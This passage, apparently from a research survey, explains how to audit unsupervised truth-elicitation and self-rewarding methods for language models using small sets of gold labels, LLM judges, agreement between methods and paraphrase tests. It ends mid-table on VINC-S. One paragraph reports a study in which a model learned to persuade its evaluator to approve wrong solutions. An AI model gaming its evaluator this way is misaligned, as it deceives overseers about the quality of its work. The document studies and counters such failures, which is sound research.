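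An obvious remedy is to add a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across problems, and this worked in the simulations. Ding then tried it on a small neural network that had to identify which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. The network no longer gave the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had started sorting the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the task. Its answers were confident and evenly balanced, so monitoring those properties would not have revealed the failure, but a couple of dozen gold labels would have shown accuracy near 50%.

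Ding also tried to predict collapse without labels, from measurements of the initial network. The predictions ranked the conditions well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.87, but greatly underestimated how often runs collapsed. In one condition, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though there was essentially no initial instability according to the theory. Users can therefore use such a predictor to decide which runs to audit first, but not to rule out collapse in any run.

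### Labels that catch the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues successfully used held-out labels to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1% of their training problems, about 174, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked, at which point accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best. If the model answers each of 174 problems once, the measured accuracy can be off by about seven points in either direction, which is precise enough to detect a collapse this large. Measuring the stopped model's accuracy then requires new labels.

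He and colleagues propose a related measure, the collapse point, which is the training step at which the match between a model's self-assigned rewards and the ground-truth rewards drops below 1%. They use it to predict how much a model would gain from training on gold answers. They list it as needing no ground truth, but computing it as defined requires gold answers. A small sample of these could be enough, since it would only have to show when the match falls to almost zero.

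As in the ICM experiments, the accuracy of the training labels can be a poor predictor of how well the trained model performs. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and it still improved on two other sets of math problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain how this can happen in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the effects of many problems, so wrong votes that push in unrelated directions largely cancel out. In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from gold answers, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the gold labels preserved that direction, but it was lost when the same share was flipped by a single rule that favored short incorrect solutions over long correct ones.

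This finding partly offsets the reports of collapse, but it covers only single updates at the checkpoints the paper examined, and training on gold answers still did better. It suggests that users should test the model itself on held-out questions and check whether its mistakes share a pattern, because errors that stem from a shared misconception can do more damage than a larger number of unrelated ones.

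The held-out questions also have to include hard ones. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority votes dropped sharply after an early peak, and it dropped more on harder problems, so a check that used only the easiest level could have caught the decline too late. Gold answers can also be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to persuade its evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Early stopping also prevented it but left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

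### What a given number of labels can detect

Collapse is easy to see because accuracy falls so far. Detecting smaller failures takes some arithmetic, which again assumes correct gold labels and a random sample of the items that matter. A sample from the wrong population can give misleading results even if it passes all these tests.

Suppose the labeling matches all n gold labels. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

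1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Thirty clean labels therefore put the error rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%, but no number of clean labels can show that it is zero.

When the sample contains some mistakes, the user needs an interval for the accuracy. The textbook formula, the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down for small samples. After 20 correct labels out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With measured accuracy a and z = 1.96, its ends are

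[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval has a lower end of 84%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many methods in simulations with samples of 15 to 100 and recommends Wilson's interval for a single yes-or-no score. It advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, because in almost every case at these sizes they missed the true value more often than they should.

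| Random gold labels | 95% interval if 90% match | Upper limit on error rate if all match | Chance of missing a failure in 1% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 14% | 82% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% | 61% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1% | 5% |

With 100 labels, a user can tell a labeling that is 90% right from one that is 75% right, but not from one that is 87% right. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

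The last column covers a labeling that is wrong on a particular 1% of items. The probability that 100 random labels all miss those items is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A 95% chance of including at least one of those items requires 299 labels, or about 3,000 if the labeling is wrong on only one item per thousand.

Sampling one item from the rare failure may not be enough to reveal it either. If the labeling also has ordinary mistakes on 10% of the other items, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of those and three from the rare failure. Those three will hardly change the accuracy figure, and the user will find the problem only by noticing what they have in common.

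Accuracy is especially uninformative when one answer dominates. Suppose 99% of a set of command sequences are safe, as in one of the training sets that Canavan and colleagues used. Labeling every sequence safe would be 99% accurate but would detect none of the unsafe ones. A random sample of 100 gold labels would have a 37% chance of including no unsafe sequences, and so of showing no errors.

### Placing audit labels where they tell more

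Stratified sampling divides the items into groups before the audit, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the data. If a labeling flags 200 of 10,000 command sequences as malicious, a random sample of 100 would contain about two of them. The user can instead check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged sequences.

If 30 of the 50 flagged sequences checked are malicious and none of the 50 unflagged ones are, the flagged group contains about 120 malicious sequences, and the user has a fair idea of how often a flag is correct. But 50 clean labels are consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8% among the other 9,800 sequences, which could mean 570 missed attacks. The flagged group may therefore contain all the malicious sequences or only about 17% of them. Dividing the unflagged group by how suspicious each sequence looks would help only if the missed attacks look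 more suspicious than the rest.

Stratification can also make an estimate of overall accuracy more precise. Suppose the method is confident about 80% of the items and wrong on 2% of those, and unsure about the other 20% and wrong on 30% of those, so its overall error rate is 7.6%. The best design gives each group labels in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate, because an error rate is harder to estimate the closer it is to 50%. Of 100 labels, 55 go to the confident group and 45 to the unsure one. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 169 randomly chosen labels.

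The gain depends on the method being less accurate where it is less confident. If both groups have an error rate of 7.6%, the same split of labels is only as good as 80 random ones. The estimate is still unbiased, but less precise. Given how confident the methods were about political claims, a cautious user would keep the split closer to the groups' real sizes.

Active testing takes the idea down to single items. The user draws items with unequal probabilities, checking suspicious ones more often, and corrects for this afterwards. If the data contain N items and each draw picks item i with probability qᵢ, the estimated error rate from n draws is

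(1/n) × Σ eᵢ / (N × qᵢ)

where eᵢ is 1 if the labeling is wrong on that item and 0 if it is right. An item that comes up twice as often as it would in a uniform sample counts half as much.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 items look doubtful, and each is three times as likely to be drawn as each of the others. Of 100 draws, about 43 are doubtful items, which get a weight of 0.47, and 57 are other items, which get a weight of 1.4. If 13 of the 43 and one of the 57 are wrong, the raw error rate is 14%. The corrected rate is (13 × 0.47 + 1 × 1.4) / 100, or about 7.5%.

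Confident mistakes are again the danger. If the user draws some confidently labeled items at a tenth of the uniform rate, each error found among them counts ten times, so the estimate can depend heavily on whether the sample happens to include one. A simple safeguard is to make half of the draws uniformly at random. Every item then has at least half its uniform chance of being drawn, so no weight exceeds 2. This also keeps part of the audit on items that the method labels with high confidence, which is where a silent failure would be.

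### Adding a cheap judge

Another way to stretch gold labels is to have a language model judge every item. Its verdicts are cheap but biased, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the gold labels to measure and remove the bias. Let y be 1 if the labeling is really right on an item and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same question. With N judged items and n gold ones, the estimate is

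accuracy = (average of f over all N items) − (average of f − y over the n gold items)

Suppose the judge approves 8,400 of 10,000 labels, and a random 100 gold labels give these results:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling is right | 75 | 3 |
| Labeling is wrong | 11 | 11 |

1. Over all items, the judge puts the accuracy at 84%.
2. On the gold items, it approves 86 labels when only 78 are right, so it is too generous by 8 points.
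3. The corrected accuracy is 84% − 8% = 76%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its variance is the sum of two parts, the variance of f divided by N and the variance of f − y divided by n. The first part is tiny when the judge has scored thousands of items, so for a given n the precision depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary from item to item. If the judge overrated every item by the same amount, the second part would be zero. Here the 95% margin is about 7.2 points, against 8.1 for the gold labels alone, so combining the judge's scores with 100 gold labels gives the same precision as 127 gold labels alone.

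A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

accuracy = (gold accuracy) + λ × (judge's average over all items − its average over the gold items)

With λ = 1, this is the original formula. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.66, which gives 76.7% and the precision of about 143 gold labels. Arawjo states the general rule. PPI++ multiplies the value of the gold labels by

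1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.30. Arawjo considers a judge worth the trouble when ρ² is at least 0.4, where it makes the labels go about 1.5 times as far, and too poor to use below 0.2. Making 100 labels do the work of 900 would take a ρ² of about 0.9.

Many judges fall well short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, predicted which of two replies people preferred and matched their choice 68.34% of the time. If both outcomes are equally common and the model errs equally often on each, ρ² is only 0.13, and adding its predictions to 100 human labels gives at most the precision of 116 human labels alone.

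A judge can also agree closely with the gold labels and still add little precision. Suppose a labeling is 95% accurate, and the judge rejects half of its mistakes along with 5% of its correct labels. The judge's verdict is right about 93% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.14 because there are so few mistakes to find. With the best weight, 100 gold labels plus the judge are as precise as about 117 gold labels alone. With λ = 1, they are only as precise as 66, so the original formula would do worse than ignoring the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same pattern for a related correction, which helps most when the true accuracy is near 50% and the judge is reliable. A judge therefore saves the fewest gold labels when the labeling is good.

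Skipping the correction is worse, yet researchers often show that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample and then run their statistics on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a spurious finding was highest at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, a level that researchers describe as almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it. Scoring thousands of items reduces the random error but not the bias, so a small bias can look like a very precise result.

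PPI requires the gold items to be a random sample, and its estimates become unreliable when there are very few of them. Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15 gold labels. Most versions of PPI also assume that the user did not choose items in response to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent extensions that relax this assumption, so PPI can be combined with active testing. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate in advance how many human labels are needed for a given precision when an LLM judge is also used. It still treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment, where verdicts involve value judgments.

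A judge helps least when it makes the same mistake as the labeling. For example, a labeling of the political statements in LIAR might follow party instead of truth, and a judge with the same leaning might approve 95% of it. On 100 randomly chosen statements with gold labels, the judge again approves 95 of the labeling's labels, but only 50 of the 100 are right. The correction lowers the accuracy estimate to 50%, and the best weight for the judge is close to zero because its approval is almost unrelated to whether a label is right. The gold labels alone are enough to reveal the failure, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

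## What does agreement between methods show?

Agreement between label-free methods can show how accurate each one is if their errors are unrelated, but methods that make the same mistakes can agree on almost every item and still be wrong. Comparing methods is attractive because it needs no gold labels. A user who can't check a labeling runs two or three other methods on the same items and trusts the answers they share.

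### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose method i is right on a share pᵢ of yes-or-no items, and method j on a share pⱼ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and equally frequent on true and false items, their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

which rearranges to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a method's edge over guessing. It is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a method worse than chance.

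The agreement rate between two methods is not enough to find their accuracies, because a rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. Three methods give three agreement rates, and so three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, A and B might agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

1. Double each rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.
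2. Multiply the two numbers that involve A and divide by the third. The edges of B and C cancel, leaving the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.
3. Take the square root. A's edge is either 0.8 or −0.8.
4. If it is 0.8, A is 90% accurate. The edges of B and C are then 0.6 and 0.4, so B is 80% accurate and C is 70% accurate.
5. If it is −0.8, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%.

Both solutions produce identical agreement rates, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which is right. CCS has the same sign ambiguity, but here it applies to three methods at once. One more fact, such as that A beats chance, is enough to resolve it. A user who checks A on five random gold labels will pick the right solution more than 99% of the time.

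The idea comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when the true answers were unknown. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates as if that guess were right. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who now look reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

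*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) shows when the calculation has a single solution. At least three of the methods must do better or worse than chance, and their edges must add up to a positive number. Weak methods need far more data, since halving every edge multiplies the number of items required by the paper's guarantee by about 16. Those items need no labels, so collecting enough of them is often practical. Once the accuracies are known, the best way to combine the answers is a vote in which each method has weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. In the example, B and C together have slightly more weight than A, and the vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than A alone. Under the mirror solution, every weight changes sign, which reverses the vote's answer on every item.

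Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried the three-method calculation on classifiers that decide whether a phrase names a river, a beverage or one of 13 other categories. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. The developers had worked hard to make the classifiers' errors independent, but the rate at which two classifiers erred together still differed from the rate independence predicts by about eight times the predicted rate, on average.

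If the methods' errors aren't independent, there are too few equations to solve for the error rates. Three methods have seven unknown error rates (one for each method, one for each pair and one for all three together) but only four agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed. With a fourth classifier added, this reduced the average miss to 0.5 points. On a second task, which matched brain scans to passages of a novel, the miss was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. The approach works when dependence is modest. If the errors overlap heavily, the solution with the least dependence is wrong, even though it fits the agreement rates as well as the correct one does.

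The formula also assumes equal error rates on true and false items, and its estimate can be wrong when they differ. Suppose half the items are true, and three methods approve all of these plus a random 40% of the false ones. Each method is 80% accurate, but any two agree on 76% of the items, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 86%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes the agreement equations for this reason. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives a method that estimates the two error rates separately, but the user must know the base rate, and finding it usually requires labels.

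### Agreement on the wrong thing

Now suppose A, B and C identify which party a political statement comes from, not whether it is true. A is right about the party 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and their errors are independent. A and B agree on 74% of the statements, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. These rates are the same as before, so the calculation again returns 90%, 80% and 70%. Those figures are correct for party. If party is unrelated to truth in this dataset, all three methods are 50% accurate on the question the user asked.

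Chang and Zhang (2026) proved a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Screening*. They assume that each AI system's output depends only on a shared representation of the item and the system's own random errors. The pattern of outputs then doesn't depend on how the representation relates to the truth. If the representation fixes the consensus answer, the same outputs are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Adding systems does not help. If knowing the party allows at most 60% accuracy in judging whether a statement is true, no vote among party-reading methods can do better.

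Other recent methods try to recover more than one shared feature. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores from a group of AI judges as a mixture of true quality and shared distractions, such as a liking for long answers. Across 12 benchmarks, separating these factors reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining the scores. Under their conditions, the judges' scores determine the hidden factors except for their signs and order, so identifying which factor is quality requires something more. By default, Zhao and colleagues pick the factor that explains the most shared variation. Where that may be wrong, one of their alternatives is to use a small set of human ratings, which serve as anchors. The default would be a poor choice for the political statements, where the strongest shared factor is probably party.

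Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, use models in which items vary in difficulty and annotators vary in ability. On most of their six datasets, the abilities and difficulties they estimated without labels closely matched the ones they estimated with labels. Their simpler models have the same mirror solution, which they avoid by starting from the majority vote. This works if the majority is usually right, which was a reasonable assumption for their human annotators but is in doubt here.

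A group of methods can also agree suspiciously often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should split. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet each side will get at least two votes on 61% of questions. A group that splits much less often may share errors or may be facing easy questions, and a user without labels has trouble telling which. Unanimity is good evidence when errors are independent, since three advisers with 80% accuracy are right 98.5% of the time when they all agree. But unanimity alone doesn't show whether a particular group is right, because its members could all be making the same error.

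### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models share errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

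This makes agreement less reassuring as models improve. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested AI judges that picked the better of two replies. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The table below gives results for 400 pairs of replies that all the groups judged.

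| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open-weight | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from competing companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak judges produced more varied errors, but the majority vote of the three strong judges was still more accurate. The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

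A low average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues created a failure in which judges that favored a reply because of its position made the majority wrong. As they increased the share of affected pairs to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent as the majority's decisions became less reliable. Identifying shared errors requires comparing the judges' answers with gold labels, and the paper's methods use about 100 of them.

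Other studies found the same pattern elsewhere:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) expected a judge from another model family to share fewer errors. Instead, a Gemma judge made errors more similar to those of a large Qwen judge than a smaller Qwen judge did.
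- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

Agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness on yes-or-no questions. When a question has many possible answers, models that fail for different reasons tend to give different wrong answers, so a large majority is unlikely to form around a wrong one. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a bound. If the wrong votes are spread evenly over L answers, no wrong answer can win more than 1/L of all the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. With three wrong answers, a share above one third is enough. True-or-false items, which label-free elicitation mostly uses, have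 only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee correctness.

### Methods that read the same model

None of these studies measured shared errors between label-free methods applied to the same model, but there is good reason to expect more of them than between different companies' models, which at least differ in training and design. Two methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B start from the same knowledge and misconceptions, and they also tend to favor similar concepts. The probes favor directions with high variance, while bootstrapping and ICM favor labels that the model can easily infer from one another, and a prominent concept fits both criteria.

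Two methods can independently find the same salient feature and both be wrong. This seems to have happened with the political statements in LIAR, where most methods followed political leaning even though the prompt asked about factual correctness. Two methods that follow political leaning will agree on most statements, and their agreement shows that political leaning is easy to read from the model.

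Canavan and colleagues used agreement directly to build some of their ensembles. They call the scheme consensus weighting:

1. Take 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components.
2. Use one probe to label the training set, and compare its labels with those of the ensemble so far.
3. If they agree on more than half of the examples, give the probe a weight of 1. Otherwise give it −1, which reverses its scores.
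4. Add the weighted scores to the ensemble and move on to the next probe.

The weights stop probes that point in opposite directions from canceling out. They do not depend on accuracy, and a probe that agrees with the ensemble on 51% of the examples gets the same weight as one that agrees on 99%. Suppose the early probes follow party, and a later one tracks the truth, which is unrelated to party in this dataset. The later probe will agree with the ensemble on about half the examples, so whether the rule adds or subtracts it is a matter of chance. The weights also do not determine which end of the finished ensemble means "true", which again requires labels.

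Canavan and colleagues also tried setting the weights using labels from an easy task, comparing numbers. With these weights, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Ensembling made the methods more robust to some distracting features, but neither way of setting the weights was reliable across the tests. One possible weakness was that probes with widely spread scores dominate the sum, but rescaling the probes to remove this advantage worsened performance on the math problems with a professor's opinion.

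### Gold labels where the methods agree

Suppose two methods label 1,000 political statements, both mostly according to party, and agree on 950. They are both right on 570 of these and both wrong on 380. Each is right on 25 of the other 50, so each is 59.5% accurate overall. A user who assumes that the methods make independent errors and have equal accuracy p would solve (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 and conclude that both are 97.4% accurate.

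A few gold labels on the items where the two methods agree can show that their errors are not independent. If they were, both methods would be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand of the 950 agreed items, but they are wrong on 40% of them. Six labels drawn at random from these items have a 95% chance of including at least one shared error, compared with about 0.4% if errors were independent. With 50 labels, of which 30 match the methods' shared answer, the 95% interval for accuracy on the agreed items is 46% to 72%.

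Labels on the 50 items where the methods disagree would not have helped much. Such labels are the best ones for choosing between two candidates, but here they would show only that each method is right on half of them. Even if the user labeled all 50 and corrected every mistake, accuracy would rise only to 62%. An audit also needs labels on items where the methods agree, roughly in proportion to their number.

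When every method contradicts a gold label, the label is worth rechecking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a benchmark of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer, and at least some of these cases came from flaws in the test. Whoever rechecks such labels should not have seen the methods' answers, and should also recheck some of the labels that match. If only the contradicted labels are rechecked, the corrections will all favor the methods.

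Users can learn more from agreement when they have gold labels for everything the methods flag, as a security team might after investigating each alert. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two each found 30 alone and six together. The second reviewer therefore found six of the first reviewer's 36. If it is no better at finding papers that the first reviewer missed, its 30 other finds imply that the first reviewer missed at least 180 good papers, and that all three missed at least 150. Under this assumption, the low agreement proves that the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. Even strong agreement would not have proved that they found most of them, because there may be good papers that none of the reviewers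 can recognize. To estimate the number missed without the assumption, the experts would have to read a random sample of the other 800 papers. Chang and Zhang calculate that 192 papers would be enough for a margin of error of five percentage points of the whole collection, however many reviewers there are.

For any two methods on yes-or-no items with definite answers, the error rates satisfy

e₁ + e₂ = (1 − a) + 2e₁₂

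where a is the agreement rate and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. Anyone can count the disagreements, 1 − a, and each one proves that one of the methods is wrong. At 95% agreement, the two error rates add up to at least 5%, so at least one method is wrong on 2.5% of the items or more. The agreement rate puts no useful upper limit on the errors, because e₁₂ is invisible without gold labels. For the political statements, the disagreements account for five points of the combined error rate of 81%, and the shared mistakes account for the other 76.

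## What does stability under rewording show?

If a method gives different verdicts on two sentences with the same meaning, one of the verdicts must be wrong, but matching verdicts can both be wrong. "Paris is in France" and "France is the country where Paris lies" are either both true or both false, so a good method should give them the same verdict, a principle called paraphrase invariance.

Testing stability under rewording requires no gold labels. As with agreement between two methods, changed verdicts prove that there are errors, but stable verdicts don't usefully limit how many there could be, because the test can't detect a mistake that occurs under both wordings.

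### Three tests that are easy to confuse

| Test | Example | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the claim | "Paris is in France" becomes "France is the country where Paris lies" | The method responds to phrasing |
| Change the prompt template | The question "Is the following correct?" now precedes the same claim | The method depends on how the user sets up the task |
| Remove an irrelevant cue | The line "A professor thinks this is false" disappears | The method follows the cue |

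A system can be stable under one kind of rewording and unstable under another. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examined four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions changed 8–23% of the answers. SlideChat was the most stable of the four, yet it changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the task varied.

The cue test works only if the cue carries no information. A professor's opinion is normally some evidence about the answer, so a sensible reader might consider it. In the experiments with Alice's stated opinion and with the professor on GSM8K, the researchers assigned the opinions at random, so following them was a mistake.

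### Changing the template

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test with no planted cue. They took TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with a true or a false answer. Chinchilla then read each pair in three templates:

- The default template gave the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false.
- The literal template first told the model to interpret questions literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths.
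- The professor template presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

The experimenters took the professor text word for word from the original TruthfulQA paper, so they had not searched for a wording that would produce an effect. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts per template. Accuracy was poor with the default template and better with the other two, especially for the principal-component probe and a standard clustering algorithm. The pattern was weaker on two older T5 models, and accuracy on one of them stayed mostly at chance.

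Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probes are sensitive to irrelevant aspects of the prompt. That is slightly too strong for this dataset, where an instruction to avoid myths is relevant. The result is still a problem for users, because they can't tell which template is best without gold labels. Training on several templates at once did not solve this problem, since it worked slightly better than a single template on some datasets and slightly worse on others.

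Labeled probes depend on the template too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by a request to judge their correctness. For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. Two perpendicular directions can both separate true from false, so a better test is to apply the plain-statement probe to the prompts with the request. Its performance on simple facts dropped sharply at some layers. Different wordings of the request produced closely aligned directions, so the direction depended mainly on whether the prompt contained a request.

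The request could also help probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic generalized weakly to facts about cities without the request, but the same kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

### Context that should and should not matter

Some context should change a probe's verdict. "The children are wet" becomes more likely after "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such a premise moved a probe's output, then replaced it with an unrelated premise or with random characters. On school science questions, an unrelated premise moved a labeled probe in Llama 2 7B about 90% as far as the real premise did, and random characters moved it slightly farther than the real premise. Training the probe on examples with relevant premises reduced these figures to 58% and 52%,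 which is still a large response to irrelevant text.

A conversation can even reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with gold labels for yes-or-no questions. When a short prompt set up an "opposite day" with examples of reversed answers, the probes scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, which should have taught the probes to separate truth from the expected reply.

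The improved probes still reversed on some questions after longer conversations. In one script, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The probes then reversed on questions about chakras but were mostly unaffected on general science questions. The model's own accuracy changed in much the same way, falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. CCS usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and was not consistently reliable even on general questions.

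Fictional stories about similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. If so, a probe may correctly identify what is true according to that role rather than what is actually true.

A single line in the prompt can be enough to give a model a role. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth probes on uncontroversial claims from Wikipedia, then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They applied the unchanged probes to 360 statements on subjects such as climate change and election integrity, and the truth ratings shifted toward the persona's politics. A probe that only detected which party a statement favors might give the same labels under both personas, and so look more stable than a probe that mostly tracks truth.

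### Building invariance into training

Instead of testing for invariance afterwards, a method can train for it. In spring 2023, a team at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and elsewhere began work on VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It extends the principal-component version of CCS, which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. For any two quantities A and B,

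Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The older method therefore already rewards two things: scores that vary a lot from claim to claim, and "Yes" and "No" scores that move in opposite directions. VINC-S gives each of these its own weight and adds two more terms. It starts with several rewordings of every claim and looks for a direction w that does well on all four:

- **Variance:** after averaging the activations over the rewordings of each claim, the scores should differ widely between claims.
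- **Paraphrase invariance:** the scores should differ little between rewordings of the same claim.
- **Negation consistency:** when the "Yes" version of a claim scores high, the "No" version should score low.
- **Supervision:** if gold labels are available, the average true statement should score far from the average false one.

The variance of the scores along w is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how each pair of activation numbers varies together. The other terms have the same form with different matrices, so they add up to a single one:

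A = α × A(variance) + β × A(invariance) + γ × A(negation) + σ × A(supervision)

The weights α, β, γ and σ are zero or positive, and A(invariance) contains a minus sign because it is a penalty. The task is now to make wᵀAw as large as possible while keeping the length of w fixed at 1. Otherwise, a longer w could raise the score without changing direction.

1. Write the constraint as wᵀw = 1 and form the expression wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1).
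2. Set its derivative with respect to w to zero. This gives 2Aw − 2λw = 0, or Aw = λw.
3. This is the definition of an eigenvector, a direction that A stretches or reverses without turning. The factor λ is its eigenvalue.
4. Put Aw = λw back into the objective. It becomes λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

"Largest" means most positive, because the invariance penalty can make some eigenvalues negative. A computer can find this eigenvector directly, without the random starting weights that make CCS results vary between runs. But −w gives the same value as w, since the two minus signs cancel. The EleutherAI team chose the sign by computing the AUROC on labeled examples.

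To see what each term can do, suppose three unrelated properties of the text lie along separate directions. A has no negation term, and every other term has a weight of 1.

| Direction | Variance between claims | Variance between rewordings | Supervision term | Variance alone | With invariance | With labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
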